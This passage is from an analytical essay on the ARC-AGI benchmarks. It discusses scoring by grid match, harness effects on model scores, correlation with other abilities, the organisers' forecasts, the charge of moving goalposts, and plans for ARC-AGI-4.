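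Chollet and colleagues also make the broader claim that AI reasoning is tied to what the model knows, while human reasoning is not tied to what people know. The benchmark does not support the claim about humans. *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize's statement of its design principles, explains that the puzzles need only knowledge that people are born with or pick up very early, so people who take the test never face a puzzle outside their own knowledge. A fair comparison would need puzzles built on concepts that people lack, and people might do badly on those.

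### Right grids from wrong rules

The official scoring is based only on comparing grids, not on how the solver arrived at them. If the test input of the sliding puzzle had only one coloured cell in each row, the program that paints the last cell of each row would produce the same grid as the program that slides the cells, and it would get full credit for the wrong rule.

In BARC's tests, about 9% of the programs that fit every example failed on the test input. That figure leaves out wrong rules that happened to produce the right grid, and most puzzles have only one test input that could expose them. Testing solvers on new inputs for the same rule would help, because a solver with a wrong rule would eventually fail on one. Michael Hodel's RE-ARC programs already generate such inputs for the public training puzzles.

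Another approach is to read the reasoning a model writes. Chollet and colleagues quote a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 writes that a solution "fails the complete set requirement" and then goes back over the arrangement of boxes. Such passages suggest that the model is checking a rule. But written reasoning may leave out some of what produced the answer, so a sensible explanation is only moderate evidence.

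Programs are stronger evidence because anyone can run them. ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra playing TU93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, in a harness where it could execute code. The model first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then one for combat and another for the patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. A system that only recognised familiar screens would not need that fourth program. The foundation notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so the comparison with people is uneven, but the programs do show the model working out rules.

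High scores do not always require long private reasoning. With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% at that setting but only 17.5% at low effort. The score may be lower at low effort because the standard harness discards private reasoning but keeps visible notes. A model that does not reason privately has to put its thinking in its visible reply, where the harness keeps it.

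Low scores are just as easy to misinterpret, because a solver can find the right rule and still make mistakes in applying it. Greenblatt blamed many of GPT-4o's failures on misread colours and off-by-one errors.

A similar dispute arose over ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found three recurring errors behind their scores below 1%. OpenAI saw similar confusion in its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but blamed much of it on the harness's poor memory.

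OpenAI had an interest in this explanation, but restoring the memory nearly tripled the model's score, and Chollet accepted the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers settings fair if they were not made for the benchmark and every customer can use them. A memory problem in the software can evidently look like a reasoning error in a transcript.

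### Do ARC scores go with other abilities?

Puzzle tests are informative about people because someone who does well on one kind of reasoning test tends to do well on others. This need not hold for machines, and a less general system can score higher than a more general one. The Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that can only fill in grids, scored 44.6% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, while GPT-4o, tested with a plain prompt and one attempt, scored 9%. Yet GPT-4o can write essays and computer programs in many languages.

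The opposite mismatch appeared in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. That month, OpenAI credited the model with solving long-standing mathematical problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called its ARC-AGI-3 result "scandalously bad and scandalously good". The score was poor compared with the model's mathematics, but well above the March record of 0.5%.

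Chollet and colleagues had given a possible explanation six months earlier. They argued that AI can reliably automate a field if the model's training covers it well and the task provides feedback that a computer can check. Mathematics meets both conditions, and they cited the gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as an example. An ARC-AGI-3 game is meant to be unfamiliar, and it gives little feedback until the player finishes a level.

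That explains part of the contrast, but the harness explains more. On the public games, the same model scored 13.3% with the official harness and more than 95% with Schema, the program-writing harness by Zeng and colleagues. A model that can score that high with this kind of help had the ability to work out the rules. OpenAI also points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This is weaker evidence, because the game's cards have written instructions and its predecessor is well known.

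A high score is fairly good evidence that a system can do the task in that setup. Because a system can score low for many reasons other than inability, a low score is poor evidence that it can't do the task.

Even within the series, success on one version has been a weak predictor of success on the next. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 when it scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.8 then scored 92.5% on the first version and 1.5% on the third, Opus 5 scored 97.5% and 30.2%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5% and 81.2%. All the ARC-AGI-3 scores are from the standard harness. By 2026 ARC-AGI-1 was too easy to predict much. The four models rank in roughly the same order on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3, but their scores span six points on the first and about 80 on the third.

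The similar order doesn't prove much either. Newer models do better at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will appear to agree if we compare models released over several years. Statisticians correct for this with a partial correlation. If r(x, y) is the correlation between two sets of scores, and t is the release date, the correlation that remains after allowing for date is

```
             r(x,y) − r(x,t) × r(y,t)
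r(x,y | t) = ─────────────────────────────────
             √[(1 − r(x,t)²) × (1 − r(y,t)²)]
```

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 with each other and each correlates at 0.93 with release date, the correlation between them is only 0.26 after controlling for release date. To show convincingly that a high ARC score reflects general reasoning, a study would need to find that, among models of about the same age and price, those with higher ARC scores also do better on unfamiliar tasks of other kinds.

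### Turning points and forecasts

ARC Prize makes a different argument for the benchmark's value on its home page. It says ARC has repeatedly identified turning points in AI progress, naming the arrival of reasoning systems and the rise of capable agents.

The record supports the first example, since ARC-AGI-1 showed a real change in models before most other tests did. Chollet and colleagues note that language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC-AGI-1 score stayed at about 34%. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says that OpenAI's models took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. The o3 preview then scored 75.7%. Reasoning models later won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at that year's ICPC, a programming contest for university teams.

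The second example is less persuasive. In mid-2026, some capable agents were already scoring 45% to 62% on the public games in ordinary coding harnesses, but the same models' official scores were still below 8%. The rise of agents therefore appeared late on the official leaderboard.

Forecasts are a harder test of the organisers' theory, because they had to commit themselves before the results came in. Four of their expectations can now be checked:

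| Source | Expectation | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *ARC Prize 2024* | Within 12 to 24 months, every leading AI system would use program synthesis or a related kind of search while answering | Broadly right, if long chains of reasoning count as search |
| *ARC Prize 2024* | Training on each test task would become popular from 2026 | Common in ARC contests, but not a known feature of the top commercial systems |
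| Chollet and colleagues | Better engineering could bring high accuracy on the grid puzzles, but low cost would need new scientific ideas | Right about accuracy, unclear about cost |
| ARC Prize | People would keep needing fewer actions than AI in ARC-AGI-3 | Wrong |

The third row is unclear because Faisal does not describe the method behind the 2026 winner's score of 91.25% at about 21 cents per puzzle. If the method was a more skilful version of Nguyen and Trinh's engineering, achieving the low cost did not require new science either.

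The last forecast is the most important, because efficient learning is the core of Chollet's definition of intelligence. The organisers expected that even an AI that solved a game would need much more exploration than a person. Brute-force agents do, but the best models tend either to fail or to understand the game and then play about as efficiently as people. With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It was more efficient than the typical successful player by the benchmark's measure.

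This is a strong result, but Chollet's formula also divides by everything the system knew and practised beforehand. Counting actions measures only the experience gained inside the game. GPT-6 Astra was trained on far more text than any tester has read, and nobody has measured how much of that text helped.

### Is each new version a moved goal?

In early 2025, *ARC Prize 2024* called ARC-AGI-1 the most important unsolved AI benchmark and said that it measured "the essence of intelligence". Models have since solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 and its two successors, but the foundation still says that none of these models is AGI, and it is already preparing a fourth version. A sceptic might reasonably suspect that no score would ever persuade the foundation to call a model AGI.

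The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* instead describes ARC-AGI-1 as a test of fluid intelligence that newer methods overpowered, as they had many earlier benchmarks. On this view, the organisers need a new test because the old one stopped measuring what it was meant to measure. But "optimisation" can mean either tuning a system to one test or making it better in general. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general language model, scores 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for two cents per puzzle, which looks more like general improvement.

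Chollet has answered the charge of moving the goal by saying that no single version was ever the goal. In December 2024 he wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize (2025) adopted this as its measure of AGI, so each version is a sample of the tasks that are still easy for people but hard for AI. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he saw the first version as exposing the limits of larger models, the second as testing whether a system can combine known concepts in new ways, and the third as testing whether it can set and pursue goals.

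The timing mostly favours Chollet against the charge that he raises the standard for AGI after systems meet it. The organisers were working on ARC-AGI-2 because they had themselves found faults in the first version. When they launched ARC-AGI-3, they said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and no leading model had then reached 1%.

His criterion has its own problems, though. Designers can nearly always find a gap if they select for it. The selection of puzzles for ARC-AGI-2, for instance, guaranteed some gap at launch. Someone could similarly collect tasks that an electrician finds easy and a particular mathematician cannot do. The collection would show a weakness in the mathematician but would hardly show that she lacks general intelligence. The criterion also ignores the many tasks that are now easy for AI and hard for people.

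Calling the tasks "easy for people" is also an overstatement, since the average tester fell far short of a perfect score on the second and third versions. If AI were compared with the average person instead of the best two in a small group, it would have closed the gap on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026.

A third difficulty is that the foundation has treated low scores as stronger evidence than high ones. *ARC Prize 2024* blamed the flat scores of 2020 to 2024 on a lack of progress towards AGI. Probability theory limits how one-sided such reasoning can be. If G is the claim that a system reasons generally, then

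P(G) = P(G | high score) × P(high score) + P(G | low score) × P(low score)

Suppose someone gives G a probability of 50%, thinks a low score is 80% likely, and would lower the probability of G to 40% after seeing one. By the equation, they must raise it to 90% after a high score. A critic who expected a low score, and would have counted it against the system, therefore has to count a high score heavily in its favour. The foundation has partly done this. It said that o3 required people to update their intuitions about AI, and it called GPT-6 Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization".

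The most useful part of Chollet's criterion may be how long each set of tasks lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before any system passed 85%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about a year, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted six months with the provider adapter. If each new set lasts less time even though its designers specialise in finding such tasks, the gap is probably shrinking. The comparison is rough, because companies also gave the benchmark far more attention after 2024.

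### What is known of ARC-AGI-4

Faisal reports that the foundation aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The benchmark will focus on what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Case and Danger similarly describe it as a test of open-ended innovation. In September, ARC Prize said it was also considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Faisal gives no format, scoring rule or human baseline for ARC-AGI-4.

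The organisers begin their case for this subject by noting that ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. They also accept that AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. They cite OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

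The foundation's *ARC-AGI Series* page, written before these results, says that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". The part about discovery is no longer true. Whether proving a famous conjecture also counts as open-ended innovation depends on how much choosing the question matters, since people had chosen this one long before.

A test of invention would be hard to reconcile with the principle behind the first three versions. Ordinary people can slide coloured squares and learn small games, but few have produced a new scientific idea. If the tasks require that much originality, people will find them hard too, and an AI's failure will no longer reveal a gap between it and the average person. The designers could avoid this by finding small acts of invention that most people manage without training, such as making up a workable game for two children.

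Scoring will also be difficult. Every ARC puzzle so far has had a correct grid or a level to finish, which a computer can check. If ARC-AGI-4 keeps an automatic check, it will provide the kind of feedback that Chollet and colleagues say makes a task easy to automate. If it relies on human judges, its scores will depend on whether the judges can recognise a good new idea.
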